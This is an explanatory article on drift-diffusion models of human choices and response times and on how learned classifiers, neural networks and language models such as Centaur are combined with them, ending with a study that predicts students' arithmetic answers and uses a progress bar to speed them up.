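# Predicting and adjusting human decisions with drift-diffusion models and learned classifiers

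## How the drift-diffusion model explains an answer and its timing

The drift-diffusion model is a mathematical account of how people choose between two answers. In the model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries. The boundary determines the answer, and the time taken to reach it is the decision time. The idea comes from statistics, where Abraham Wald published an efficient test in 1945 for deciding between two hypotheses using noisy data. According to *The Drift Diffusion Model* (Krajbich, 2026), cognitive scientists later applied the idea to human choices and response times (the time from when a question appears to when the person answers).

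Machine learning can also predict what a particular person will do next, using records of people's past answers and response times rather than a theory of how people decide. Researchers have begun to combine the two approaches. A learned model produces an estimate for a given person and question, and the drift-diffusion model uses it to predict the answer and how long it will take. These predictions can also help change what people do, for example by determining when to show them a stimulus that speeds them up.

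### The parts of a single decision

Suppose a woman studies a list of words that includes "harbour". Later, the word appears on a screen, and she presses one key for "yes" if she thinks it was on the list and another for "no" if she thinks it was not.

Her memory supplies evidence, some of it for "yes" and some for "no". In the model, X is the running total of evidence for "yes" minus evidence for "no". The boundary for "yes" is at +a and the boundary for "no" is at −a, so a is the amount of net evidence she needs before she will answer. The drift, v, is the average rate at which X moves towards one answer, here "yes". The drift will be higher if she saw "harbour" three times during study than if she saw it once.

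She makes mistakes because noise, of size s, pushes the evidence up or down at random from instant to instant. With drift alone, she would reach the right answer every time. The starting point is the level of evidence before she considers the word. Zero means no bias, but if she knows that most of the test words come from the list, she may start closer to "yes". The non-decision time is the time she needs to read the word and move her finger. Her response time is the decision time plus the non-decision time.

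One equation covers the decision itself:

$$dX = v\,dt + s\,dW$$

In a short stretch of time dt, the evidence changes by v dt plus a random amount s dW, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and variance s² dt. The evidence path, which is the course of the evidence within one decision, is therefore ragged. In *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006) simulated 100,000 decisions with drift, noise and boundary all equal to 1. On average the paths moved towards the correct boundary, but noise made them "hesitate and backtrack", and some ended at the wrong one.

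The unit of evidence is arbitrary. Doubling v, a and s together changes nothing observable, so researchers have to fix one of the three, usually the noise, s. Setting s to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016) point out in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* that much of the literature uses 0.1. Many papers also place the boundaries at 0 and a, so a is the whole distance between them rather than half of it. Published drift and boundary values are hard to interpret without knowing both conventions.

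### Accuracy, time and the trade-off between them

For a person who starts without bias, two short formulas follow from the equation. The probability of a right answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2va/s^2}}$$

and the mean decision time is

$$T = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{va}{s^2}\right)$$

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows.

The evidence ends at +a with probability P and at −a otherwise, so its final value averages a(2P − 1). Evidence accrues at an average rate of v per second, so the mean time is a(2P − 1)/v. This matches the formula for time because 2P − 1 equals the tanh term.

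With the noise at 1 and time in seconds, three cases show how the quantities behave.

| Drift (v) | Boundary (a) | Share of right answers | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 s |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.92 s |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.32 s |

Halving the drift, as a harder question does, makes the woman slower and less accurate. Lowering the boundary from 1 to 0.6 makes her less cautious, so she answers 0.44 seconds sooner but is 11 percentage points less accurate. This is the speed-accuracy trade-off, and each gain in accuracy takes more time as the boundary rises: doubling it from 1 to 2 adds about 10 points, bringing her to 98%, but takes another 1.17 seconds.

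So a slow answer has at least two possible explanations, a hard question or a careful person. The hard question in the table has a mean decision time of 0.92 seconds, and 73% of the answers are right. A careful person on an easy question, with the drift at 1 and the boundary raised to 1.14, takes almost the same time on average, 0.93 seconds, but gets 91% right. Decision time alone can't distinguish the two cases.

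Measuring accuracy as well as time makes it possible to estimate drift and boundary separately, because there are now two measurements for two unknowns. When s is 1, accuracy alone gives their product, va = ½ ln(P/(1 − P)). Accuracy and time together give their ratio, v/a = (2P − 1)/T. For example, an accuracy of 0.88 and a time of 0.76 seconds give the correct value of 1 for both drift and boundary. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses the equation for the ratio v/a to estimate people's preferences.

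The calculation needs averages over many answers and the non-decision time. Suppose the woman spends 0.3 seconds reading and pressing, and an analyst forgets to subtract it. Her mean decision time then appears to be 1.06 seconds. The same two relations give a drift of about 0.85 and a boundary of about 1.18, which make her appear more cautious and the question appear harder than they really are.

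There is also a limit to how much difficulty can slow her down. As the drift falls to zero, accuracy falls to one half and the mean decision time approaches a²/s², which is 1 second when a and s are both 1. Even with no drift, noise eventually carries the evidence to a boundary. A mean decision time above a²/s² requires a higher boundary or some process that the model leaves out.

*The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) reports experiments that tested the model on students. They saw a display of dots, some moving together to the left or right and the rest at random, and had to identify the direction. In one experiment with 15 students, the probability that a dot moved with the others ranged from 5% to 50%. As it rose, accuracy increased from 58% to 94% and mean response time fell from about 660 to about 550 milliseconds. The model fitted the results at all six levels of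 difficulty with only the drift varying between them. The fitted non-decision time was 418 milliseconds, so well over half of the mean response time at every level was spent on processes other than weighing evidence.

In another experiment they told 14 students to be fast in some blocks of trials and accurate in others. The boundary was about 40% wider under the accuracy instruction, while drift depended only on the dots. The students' median response times grew by 120 to 200 milliseconds and their accuracy improved by no more than 6 percentage points, a small gain for the added time, as the formulas would lead one to expect.

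These experiments also bear out the model's prediction about the spread of response times. Most response times cluster at the fast end, with a long tail of slow ones. Lower drift lengthens the tail but barely moves the fast end. Ratcliff and McKoon report that the time by which 90% of answers have been given typically increases about four times as much as the time by which 10% have. In the dot experiment with six levels of difficulty, the tail moved by as much as 300 milliseconds and the fast end by less than 40. A wider boundary moves both, with the 90% point increasing about twice as much as the 10% point. Difficulty and caution therefore change the distribution differently, even when they produce the same average response time.

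### Right answers, wrong answers and variation between trials

The basic model incorrectly predicts that right and wrong answers have exactly the same distribution of decision times if the person starts without bias. This error troubled the field for years.

The model predicts that right answers and errors have the same distribution of response times, although most people would expect haste to make errors quicker or confusion to make them slower. To see why, compare "harbour" with a mirror-image word, one that was not on the list and whose drift is −v. Any evidence path that has reached height X is more likely under drift +v than under −v by a factor of exp(2vX/s²), which depends on where the path is and not on how long it took to get there. A path that reaches the upper boundary is at height a, so the factor is exp(2va/s²) whenever it arrives. By symmetry, reaching the upper boundary with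 drift −v is as likely as reaching the lower one with drift +v. Right answers therefore outnumber wrong ones in the same proportion at every response time. With drift, boundary and noise all at 1, the proportion is about 7.4 to 1, which is the 88% accuracy in the table. The same argument gives the accuracy formula.

Accuracy is independent of decision time if and only if the boundary stays constant during the decision. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) proves this general version and credits the original result to Stone (1960). If the boundary falls over time, later answers are less accurate. Researchers still dispute whether the boundary falls in people.

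The basic model failed to fit the data almost from the start. According to Ratcliff and McKoon, errors are usually slower than right answers when the task is hard or the instructions stress accuracy, and faster when the task is easy or the instructions stress speed. To fix the mismatch, Ratcliff in 1978 let the drift vary from one trial to the next, even for questions that look equally hard, because people remember some words on a list better than others and their attention wanders.

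Suppose, using the table's values, that half the words have a drift of 1 and half a drift of 0.5, with the boundary at 1 throughout. Right and wrong answers both take 0.76 seconds on average for the well-remembered words, and both take 0.92 seconds for the poorly remembered ones. The poorly remembered words produce 27 errors per hundred answers, compared with 12 for the well-remembered words. When the two kinds are pooled, errors average 0.87 seconds and right answers 0.84, because most of the errors come from the poorly remembered words, which take longer whether the answer is right or wrong.

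The gap is small here because the two drifts are close. *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions* (Ratcliff and Rouder, 1998) gives an example with a larger gap. It mixes equal numbers of decisions that take 400 milliseconds and are correct 95% of the time with decisions that take 600 milliseconds and are correct 80% of the time. Correct answers then take 491 milliseconds on average, and errors take 560.

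To explain fast errors, the model instead needs a starting point that varies between trials. The effect can be calculated with the formulas of Srivastava and colleagues, which cover any starting point. With drift, boundary and noise all set to 1, suppose the evidence starts at −0.5, halfway to the wrong boundary. Accuracy drops to 64%, and errors take 0.42 seconds on average, against 0.99 for right answers, because the wrong boundary is closer. Starting at +0.5 swaps these times, but only 3% of answers are then wrong. If half the trials start at each point, nearly all the errors come from trials that start nearer the wrong boundary, so errors average 0.46 seconds and right answers 0.65.

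Ratcliff and Rouder combined both sorts of variation and could then reproduce slow errors, fast errors and even a switch from one to the other within a single person's data. With this variation included, the simple formulas for accuracy and mean time no longer hold, and researchers have to compute the predictions numerically. Ratcliff and McKoon also report that estimates of the variation are less accurate than those of drift or boundary, partly because they depend on errors, which are few. A critic could fairly say that the extra parameters were added to make the model fit. They do at least correspond to plausible kinds of variation, and the 1978 model already included variation in drift, for reasons to do with memory, before anyone had a full account of error times.

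### The decisions the model was built for

Ratcliff (1978) designed the model in *A Theory of Memory Retrieval* for the kind of task in the example. A person studies a set of items, sees a test item and decides whether it was in the set. In Ratcliff's theory, the person compares the test item with every item in the set at once, and each comparison is a separate diffusion process. The person answers "yes" if any comparison finds a match and "no" only after all of them have failed. The drift of each comparison depends on how closely the two items match. A person who wants to be more accurate moves the boundaries farther apart.

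Researchers have since applied the model well beyond memory research. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* (2018) describes it as a common measurement tool and lists studies of ageing, attention deficit disorder, implicit racial associations and the effect of alcohol on detecting movement. Researchers in such studies assume the model rather than test it. They fit it to each group's answers and times, then ask whether the groups differ in drift, boundary or non-decision time.

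That use depends on how well the model matches the task, and the model's own developers set strict limits. Ratcliff and McKoon write that it should apply only to fairly fast, single-stage, two-choice decisions, with mean response times below about 1 to 1.5 seconds. They give reasoning tasks as an example of what this excludes. Ratcliff and Rouder are a little less strict about the one-second limit, but they suspect that much longer response times reflect several attempts at a decision, perhaps with different information or a different boundary each time. The model was not made to describe someone working through a calculation in steps or reading a paragraph before answering. It may still fit the response times from such tasks, but a good fit would then be weaker evidence that the drift and boundary correspond to anything in the person's head.

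### Terms from machine learning

A response predictor is a learned model that estimates a person's answer, response time or both. A training procedure uses many past examples, such as questions paired with people's answers, to adjust the numbers inside the model until its outputs are close to the recorded responses. This procedure doesn't require a theory of how people decide, such as the drift-diffusion model's account of evidence and boundaries.

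A *classifier* is a learned model that assigns each case to a category. Given a question and some facts about the woman, it might output "yes" or "no", usually with a probability. This predictor probability is the estimated chance that she will give that answer. It is separate from her confidence, which is her own sense of how likely she is to be right. For example, a classifier may assign a 95% probability to her getting a question wrong while she feels no doubt at all.

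A *regressor* outputs a number instead of a category, such as a response time of 0.84 seconds. A common measure of its accuracy is the mean absolute percentage error, the average size of its errors as a share of the true values. If the true time was 1 second, a forecast of 0.9 seconds is off by 10%. People mostly use logistic regression as a classifier, despite its name. Its formula has the same shape as the drift-diffusion model's formula for accuracy, so fitting it to choices alone can recover the product of drift and boundary but cannot separate them. This is one reason to record response times as well.

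A *support vector machine* is a classifier that treats each example as a point in space, with one coordinate for each measured feature. It looks for the surface that separates the two categories with the widest possible gap. Only the examples nearest the gap, called support vectors, determine where the surface goes. A new case's category depends on which side of the surface it falls. The case's distance from the surface roughly indicates how clear-cut it is, but converting that distance into a probability takes another step.

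A *recurrent network* is a neural network (a model made of many simple connected units) that reads a sequence one item at a time. After each item, it updates an internal state that summarizes the sequence so far, and it uses that state when it reads the next item. This design suits data where order matters, such as the words of a question or a person's answers over the past ten minutes.

*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error from rewards. A program, called an agent, takes an action, receives a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward over the long run. The designer decides what counts as reward, which could be as simple as a person answering faster. Psychologists use the same mathematics to describe people. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (Bian, Guo and Wang, 2025) describes a person who expects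 a certain reward from each option and, after seeing the actual reward, corrects the expectation by a fraction of the difference. If the fraction is 0.1, someone who expected 0.5 and received 1 will expect 0.55 next time.

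## Ways to combine a learned predictor with evidence accumulation

The drift-diffusion model describes answers that people have already given, and by itself it is little help in predicting answers to a new question. In Ratcliff and McKoon's dot experiment, the drift for each level of difficulty came from the students' responses at that level. A researcher could guess the drift for a new level from the share of dots moving together, but photographs and sentences can't be placed on a scale like that. According to *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks*, drift-diffusion models accurately capture how accuracy rises with time but cannot take an image as input.

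An ordinary classifier can label a photograph that was not in its training data, but it does the same amount of calculation for every photograph, so nothing in it corresponds to a slow answer. It also gives the same photograph the same label every time, whereas people often change their answers. Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, showed 60 people noisy pictures of digits, each picture twice. On average, people changed their answer on 36% of the pictures.

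A combined model should take a new question and predict both a person's answer and their response time. Xu and Zhang built a system that does this for arithmetic questions.

### Learning the drift from the question

One way is to keep the accumulation model and have a learned model supply its drift. *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues, 2024) does this for an online game called Lost in Migration. Players see a small flock of birds and press an arrow key to show which way the central bird is pointing, ignoring the others. A convolutional network, a neural network designed for images, takes in the pixels and outputs four average drifts, one for each direction. Each drift sets the average rate at which a running total grows, and the first of the four totals to reach a boundary determines the answer and the response time.

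The race follows the linear ballistic accumulator model. Each total moves in a straight line, without the random jitter of a drift-diffusion path, but its drift and starting level vary randomly from trial to trial. The researchers chose this structure in advance. For each player, they then fitted the network's weights, the boundary, the spread of starting levels and the non-decision time together, using that player's answers and response times.

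They fitted one such model to each of 75 players, aged 23 to 87, who had all played at least 25,000 trials, and tested the models on screens kept out of the training data. Across players, the correlation between real and predicted values was 0.99 for mean response time and 0.91 for accuracy. These correlations are less impressive than they look because each model was trained on thousands of one player's answers, and that player's past average would probably have predicted the mean response time about as well.

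Predicting differences within one player's results is a harder test. The birds could appear in seven layouts, and 60 players were reliably faster on some layouts than on others. For these players, the median correlation between real and predicted times across layouts was 0.67. For the flock's position on the screen, the median correlation was 0.78 horizontally and 0.55 vertically. So the networks had learned something, but far from everything, about which screens slow a particular player down.

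The models also differed from the players when the surrounding birds pointed a different way from the central one. The players' fast answers tended to be less accurate than their slow ones, while the models' fast answers were more accurate. Jaffe and colleagues think this may be because their network doesn't account for how vision changes during a trial. It produces one set of drifts per screen, whereas a person may respond to the whole flock at first and pick out the central bird a moment later.

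The input can also be a social situation. *Predicting human cooperation* (Alvarez-Zuzek, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2024) models players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but everyone does worse if all defect. The model calculates each round's drift, boundary, starting point and non-decision time from the players' interactions in earlier rounds. The researchers chose the form of these calculations, kept the standard drift-diffusion formulas, and fitted only the coefficients to training data.

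They then predicted the distribution of response times in each round of a separate test dataset, for cooperation and defection separately. R², the share of the variation in the observed values that the predictions account for, exceeded 0.75 in every round and reached 0.98 in round 51. These predictions, made from earlier rounds, had R² values similar to those of a drift-diffusion model fitted directly to each round after it had ended.

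The hindsight model is a demanding comparison because it uses the data it describes, but comparing against it doesn't measure how much the players' history contributed. If response times change little between rounds, reusing the last round's distribution might also score well.

The parameters were less stable. The predicted and hindsight values followed similar trends but differed from round to round, especially for the starting point. Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues point out that more than one combination of the four parameters may fit the data well. A model can therefore predict how long a group of players will take without reliably measuring how cautious or biased they are.

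### Networks that produce the response time themselves

A network can generate its own response time if it stops early on some inputs and late on others. *Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time* (Kumbhar, Sizikova and colleagues, 2020) uses an image classifier that can give an answer at any of seven exits at increasing depths. Later answers are more accurate but need more computation, and the amount of computation stands in for time.

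Five people in their early twenties learned to name the object in a small grey photograph when a beep sounded, 200 to 1,000 milliseconds after the photograph appeared. Their accuracy rose with the time allowed, and the network's rose along a similar curve with the amount of computation. But the researchers could adjust several things to make the curves match. They chose by eye how to convert computation into time, counting a million operations as about 55 milliseconds after a fixed delay of 400 milliseconds. They took the human curve from one observer, the only one of the five who knew the purpose of the experiment. The network's pictures also needed roughly 12 times as much noise as the people's to lower its accuracy to the human level. Because the beep determined when people answered, the experiment couldn't test whether the network predicts when a person would choose to answer.

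Rafiei and colleagues' network, RTNet, accumulates evidence more literally. Training gives each connection a range of plausible weights instead of the single fixed weight used in an ordinary network. To classify a picture of a digit, the program draws one weight from each range, runs the picture through the network, and adds the output for each digit to that digit's running total. It repeats this with newly drawn weights until one total reaches a threshold, and the number of runs is the response time. The random weights make the totals noisy, so the same picture can produce different answers and response times.

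RTNet adds up the evidence for each answer separately, as in the bird game, whereas in the drift-diffusion model evidence for one answer counts against the other. This matters for close calls, because RTNet stops as soon as the total for "4" reaches the threshold, even if the total for "9" is only just behind. Rafiei and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is not optimal, but note that human decisions often aren't either.

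To test the network, they gave 60 people a digit task. On each trial, a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 appeared for 300 milliseconds under visual noise. The person pressed a key to report the digit, then rated their confidence from 1 to 4. There were 480 pictures, half with light noise and half with heavy noise. The instructions stressed speed for half the pictures at each noise level and accuracy for the other half. Each person saw every picture twice, for a total of 960 trials.

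The researchers trained RTNet to recognise digits, not to imitate people. They then adjusted the amount of noise in the network's pictures to match overall human accuracy, and the threshold to match human accuracy under each instruction. These were the only adjustments based on human data, so the predicted response times were not fitted to human response times. They trained 60 copies from different random starting weights and averaged the copies' outputs to predict people's results on individual pictures.

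The copies reproduced the main patterns in the human data. Harder pictures took longer for all 60 people and for 58 of the 60 copies. Wrong answers took longer than right ones and came with lower confidence. Response times had the usual long tail of slow answers. But RTNet was more consistent than people, changing its answer on only 20% of repeated pictures.

A drift-diffusion or race model can reproduce all these patterns too, but it can't predict that one particular smudged "7" will take longer than another. Rafiei and colleagues compared RTNet with three other networks on this kind of prediction. MSDNet has early exits, like the classifier in the beep experiment. BLNet feeds each layer's output back into itself at the next step. CNet delays signals between its layers, so that its early answers rest on incomplete information. The researchers correlated each network's results with each person's,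 picture by picture. They also correlated each person's results with the average of the other 59 people's, and treated that correlation as the ceiling, since even a perfect model of the average person couldn't be expected to beat it.

| Network | Accuracy | Response time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTNet | 62.5% | 79.6% | 64.8% |
| BLNet | 0% | 64.4% | 54.1% |
| MSDNet | 16.1% | 50% | 51.3% |
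| CNet | 16.1% | 20.3% | 40.5% |

The percentages are shares of the ceiling correlation, so RTNet's 79.6% is not the share of response times it predicted correctly.

Part of each correlation also comes from differences between the four conditions, since any model that is slower on noisy pictures will correlate with people who are slower on them. Within each condition, RTNet's predictions still correlated with people's accuracy, response time and confidence. It still predicted response times better than the other three models, but it no longer predicted confidence better than BLNet and MSDNet. RTNet may predict response times better partly because it can run any number of times, whereas CNet and MSDNet can produce only as many different response times as they have blocks or layers.

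RTNet predicts the average person's behavior rather than a particular person's. It predicted the whole group's response times better than any single participant's times did, although it had the advantage of being averaged over 60 copies, while each person saw each picture only twice. It did best on the people who were most typical of the group. RTNet is hard to fit to individuals because it runs slowly and has millions of weights. In a follow-up on confidence, *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, the researchers still had to fit its two main performance parameters to averaged data.

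*RTify* (2024) uses human response times to train recurrent networks, treating the number of steps a network takes as its response time. Standard training relies on small, smooth changes, but a step count changes in whole numbers, so the method uses an approximation that lets training push the count towards the human time. The same approximation can instead train a network for the best trade-off between speed and accuracy without human data, and the resulting times also account well for human ones.

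*Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (Johnson, Krouglova and colleagues, 2025) also avoids fitting its model to human data. The first part of the model learns to encode pictures as the firing rates of simulated neurons, with a penalty for firing too much. The neurons then fire randomly at those rates. A second network, trained on correctly labelled digits, updates the probability of each digit as the spikes arrive. The model answers when the entropy of these probabilities falls below a threshold. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely.

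With two equally likely answers and questions of equal difficulty, the entropy stopping rule is equivalent to the fixed boundary of the drift-diffusion model. As in the earlier argument about errors, the odds between the two answers depend only on the height of the evidence path, so each height corresponds to one probability and therefore one level of entropy. When drift, boundary and noise are all 1, the model stops once either answer reaches a probability of 88%. The entropy rule also works for ten digits or any other number of options.

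The model's response times have a long slow tail and grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of options, a regularity in human data known as Hick's law. A lower threshold makes the model slower and more accurate. Johnson and colleagues compare only the general shape of these patterns with human results. Their model explains why such patterns might arise in an efficient system, but its times are in arbitrary units, so it doesn't yet predict how many milliseconds a person will take.

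### Estimating a person's parameters during a session

A system that adapts to someone while they work needs to estimate that person's drift and boundary quickly. The standard method, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), is slow because it tries thousands of parameter values in turn, keeps those that explain the data well, and has to start again for every new dataset.

Amortised inference does most of the computation before the researcher analyses any real data. The researcher simulates answers and response times from many sets of parameters, then trains a network to infer the parameters from the simulated data. The trained network can process a real person's data in a fraction of a second, and it outputs a range of plausible values for each parameter as well as a best estimate. The network's input doesn't include the questions themselves. The network replaces the fitting procedure and leaves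 the drift-diffusion model unchanged.

Such a network normally works only for the experimental design it was trained on. If it learned from simulations with two levels of difficulty, it can't process an experiment with four. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Divide-and-conquer*, solve this by splitting the data into pairs of levels. Four levels make six possible pairs, and each level belongs to three of them. They therefore divide the trials at each level into three parts, one for each pair, so that no trial is used twice. One network trained on pairs can then process all six.

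The drift-diffusion model treats trials as independent, so the probability of the full dataset is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

$$p(x \mid \theta) = \prod_{q=1}^{6} p(S_q \mid \theta)$$

Here θ denotes the parameters, x all the data, and S_q the trials in one pair. The researchers combine the six sets of estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Each set includes the network's initial assumptions about which parameter values are likely, so the researchers apply a final correction to count those assumptions only once.

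Training took 20 minutes. After that, the network needed about 0.7 seconds to process 100 simulated datasets. MCMC took 7.5 seconds for a single dataset with 100 trials at each level of difficulty, and 39 seconds with 500. The gain in speed cost some accuracy. With 100 trials per level, the average error in drift was about 0.22, against 0.19 for MCMC on the undivided data. The error in the distance between the boundaries was 0.11, against 0.06. With 500 trials per level, the errors in drift fell to about 0.09 and 0.08. (The noise was 1 throughout, and most of the true drifts were between 0 and 4.)

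Wu and colleagues suggest that fast estimation would let an experiment choose each stimulus based on the answers so far. The calculation is now fast enough, but collecting the answers still takes time. Four levels with 100 trials each would take over 13 minutes at two seconds per answer. The independence assumption could also fail in a long session, because people get tired, improve with practice and react to whatever the system does. All the test data came from simulated drift-diffusion processes, so the errors above are those to expect when the model is exactly right.

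### Foundation models of behaviour

Since 2025, researchers have also built models of behaviour that cover many experiments at once. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama, a large language model from Meta, on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, reads the instructions and everything the participant has done so far, and gives a probability for each possible next choice. In all but one of the experiments compared, it predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did.

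Centaur's training included no response times, but the researchers tested whether its probabilities could predict them. They drew on the idea behind Hick's law, that people take longer when the answer is more uncertain. For nearly 4 million responses, they calculated the entropy of Centaur's probabilities and regressed log response time on log entropy. The R² was 0.87 with Centaur's entropies, 0.75 with those from the original Llama, and 0.77 with those from the specialised models.

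The 0.87 is a conditional R², which counts the variation in response times explained by uncertainty together with the variation explained by separate adjustments for groups in the data, typically individual people or experiments. Some of the score may therefore reflect only that some people are slow and some tasks are long. The gap between 0.87 and 0.75 or 0.77 is better evidence that Centaur's probabilities carry useful information about response times. Even so, the regression was fitted to these same response times, and describing them is easier than predicting new ones.

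Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object to treating Centaur's accurate predictions as evidence that it works the way the human mind does. They argue that Centaur was trained to match human responses, and that very different mechanisms can produce the same responses. The same caution applies to the result on response times. A model trained on choices learns which questions divide people, and those questions also tend to take longer, so entropy would be linked to response time whether or not anything in the model resembles human deliberation. This is a good objection to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it matters much less for forecasting, which only requires the predicted times to be right.

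Language models can also predict response times directly from a few examples in the prompt. In *Path to Intelligence* (2025), the typical error fell from 27.2 time steps with one example to 6.4 with six. Averaging the example times would also get more accurate as examples are added, so the improvement could come entirely from learning a person's usual speed.

In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) built a model from a few established principles of memory and learning. It predicted choices in new sessions better than Centaur did in 47 of 62 studies, with about 100,000 times fewer parameters. The model outputs a probability for each button a participant could press, so researchers could use these probabilities in the same regression on response times.

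### What a fair test needs

A model can predict response times well without using any information about the questions. Suppose one person takes 0.5 or 0.7 seconds to answer, depending on the question, and another takes 1.1 or 1.3. A model that always predicts 0.6 for the first person and 1.2 for the second accounts for 90% of the variation in response times, with a mean absolute percentage error of about 13%. But because it predicts the same time for every question a person answers, it can't be used to identify which questions that person will find hard.

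A fair test compares the predictor with each person's average. For a new user, that average can come from their first few answers, as long as the predictor also gets those answers.

The test should also include people who were not in the training data. Higashi (2026), in *Predicting human decision-making across task conditions via individuality transfer*, left out one participant at a time, trained on the rest and predicted the missing person's choices. The participants were 81 people playing a sequential decision game and the 60 people from the RTNet experiment. In the game, Higashi also used the model built for one participant to predict another. The more the two models' summaries of their players differed, the worse the predictions were. Swapping models is a useful check that a system has learned about individuals, not just people in general, and it would work equally well for response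 times.

Testing a predictor on new questions matters as much as testing it on new people. If researchers split their data at random, the same question can end up in both the training and the test set, and the predictor can do well by repeating that question's response time from training. The tests in the bird game and the digit task both used new images of a familiar kind. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) sets a harder test by withholding whole tasks, as well as participants, from training. It predicts what people do in one task from what they did in another.

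A predictor should also be tested on the whole distribution of response times, separately for right and wrong answers. A hard question and a careful person can produce almost the same mean decision time, so a predictor could match the means and still confuse the two. The models of the bird game matched mean times almost exactly but reversed the relation between speed and accuracy on conflicting screens, and the researchers found this only because they compared accuracy at different speeds. The slow tail of the distribution is especially important for a system that intervenes when someone seems to be stuck.

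Published work often falls short of these standards. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that apply accumulation models to traffic, including decisions about when to brake, cross a road or overtake. Most of those that estimated parameters pooled the data from all participants, and most never tested their model on new data. A boundary estimated from pooled data may describe none of the drivers, since combining a cautious driver with a hasty one gives a value in between.

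## A system that predicts arithmetic answers and response times

*Modeling Human Cognition with a Hybrid Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Xu and Zhang, 2023) describes a system that predicts how a student will answer an arithmetic question, how long the answer will take, and how that time changes when an on-screen progress bar marks the passing seconds. Xu and Zhang, two engineers from the University of California San Diego, wanted to use simulated students to train a second program that decides when to show the bar. They later ran a trial with 80 real students, and the second program controlled the bar for half of them.

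They have revised the work twice. Xu and Zhang (2023) gave a fuller account that December in *Modelling human logical reasoning process in dynamic environmental stress with cognitive agents*. Xu and Zhang (2025) presented a version with more tasks, *CogReact*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The experiment, the design, and the classifier and regressor scores described below come from the December 2023 version. The complete system's error comes from a related 2025 paper.

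### The task and the students

A typical question is 61 ≡ 25 (mod 4), which asks whether the difference between 61 and 25 is divisible by 4. The difference is 36, so the right answer is "true". Students answer by clicking "true" or "false". When the progress bar is on, it appears above the question, grows by one unit each second, and restarts after five seconds. Xu and Zhang chose a bar over a clock so that students would feel some urgency without reading the exact time. They told students to prioritize accuracy over speed, and paid them between $10 and $100 based on the same priorities.

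Xu and Zhang recruited 50 people. Six took part in a pilot study, two withdrew and three did not finish. Xu and Zhang removed three more as extreme outliers, which left 36 students in four groups. Each student answered 300 questions a day for two days.

| Group | When the bar appeared | Students analysed | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 10 | −1.2% |
| Static | On every question | 9 | −5.4% |
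| Random | On half the questions, at random | 7 | −10.5% |
| Rule | After slow, inaccurate answers | 10 | −3.4% |

The rule used the last 20 answers and showed the bar only if response times were long and increasing, accuracy was low, and the bar had not already appeared too often or too recently.

Xu and Zhang say the dataset's 21,157 responses came from 50 participants, but the count almost certainly covers only 36 students, since 36 students with 600 questions each would give 21,600 responses.

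The random group sped up significantly more than the group without a bar (p = 0.039 after correction for multiple comparisons). Xu and Zhang report no other significant difference between groups. They attribute the result to students getting used to a bar that is always or never there, but being unable to anticipate a random one.

The 10.5% figure may be unreliable, partly because the random group had only seven students. Xu and Zhang had divided 44 people evenly into groups of 11, so this group lost four members, while the group without a bar lost one. If the students who left were those who coped badly with an unpredictable bar, the results from the remaining seven would make the bar look more effective than it is.

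The uncertainty is also larger than it appears. Xu and Zhang give the averages as −0.105 ± 0.025 and −0.012 ± 0.021 and label the ± values standard deviations. If students varied that little, the p-value would be far smaller than 0.039. The values make sense as standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average. Read that way, they give a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 16 percentage points, before any correction, for the 9.3-point difference between the groups.

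The percentages also leave out any immediate effect of the bar, because Xu and Zhang compared each student's later answers with the first 60 of the session, when the bar was already in use. The experiment measured how much more the students sped up over the rest of the session, not the difference between questions with the bar and questions without it.

Accuracy did not differ between groups (p = 0.97). Xu and Zhang expected this because of their instructions, and they let the bar affect only response time in their model. But the groups had only seven and ten students, so a small loss of accuracy could easily have gone unnoticed. If students normally get 96% of the questions right, lowering the boundary in the drift-diffusion model enough to save 10.5% of the decision time would reduce accuracy to about 95%.

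### Predicting the answer

The system begins with a recurrent network that learns to do the arithmetic. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is designed to retain information over many steps, and its internal state has 256 numbers. It reads the question's 11 characters one at a time, each encoded as a list of 17 numbers that are all zero except for a 1 that identifies the character. For 61 ≡ 26 (mod 4), it should output 3, the remainder when 61 − 26 = 35 is divided by 4.

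This training involves no students. Xu and Zhang generated all the questions their format allows (a little over 20,000), trained the network on 80% of them, and tested it on the rest. It answered about 99.6% of the test questions correctly, making 16 mistakes on 4,083 questions.

They then use the 256 numbers as a description of the question, reasoning that a network that has learned to solve these questions will represent whatever makes one harder than another. The 256 numbers and the trial number go into two support vector machines. A classifier predicts the student's answer, with a probability, and a regressor predicts the response time without the bar. The trial number is useful because students get faster during a session. Across all groups, they were 3.1% faster in the second fifth of the session than in the first, and 7.2% faster in the last fifth than in the first.

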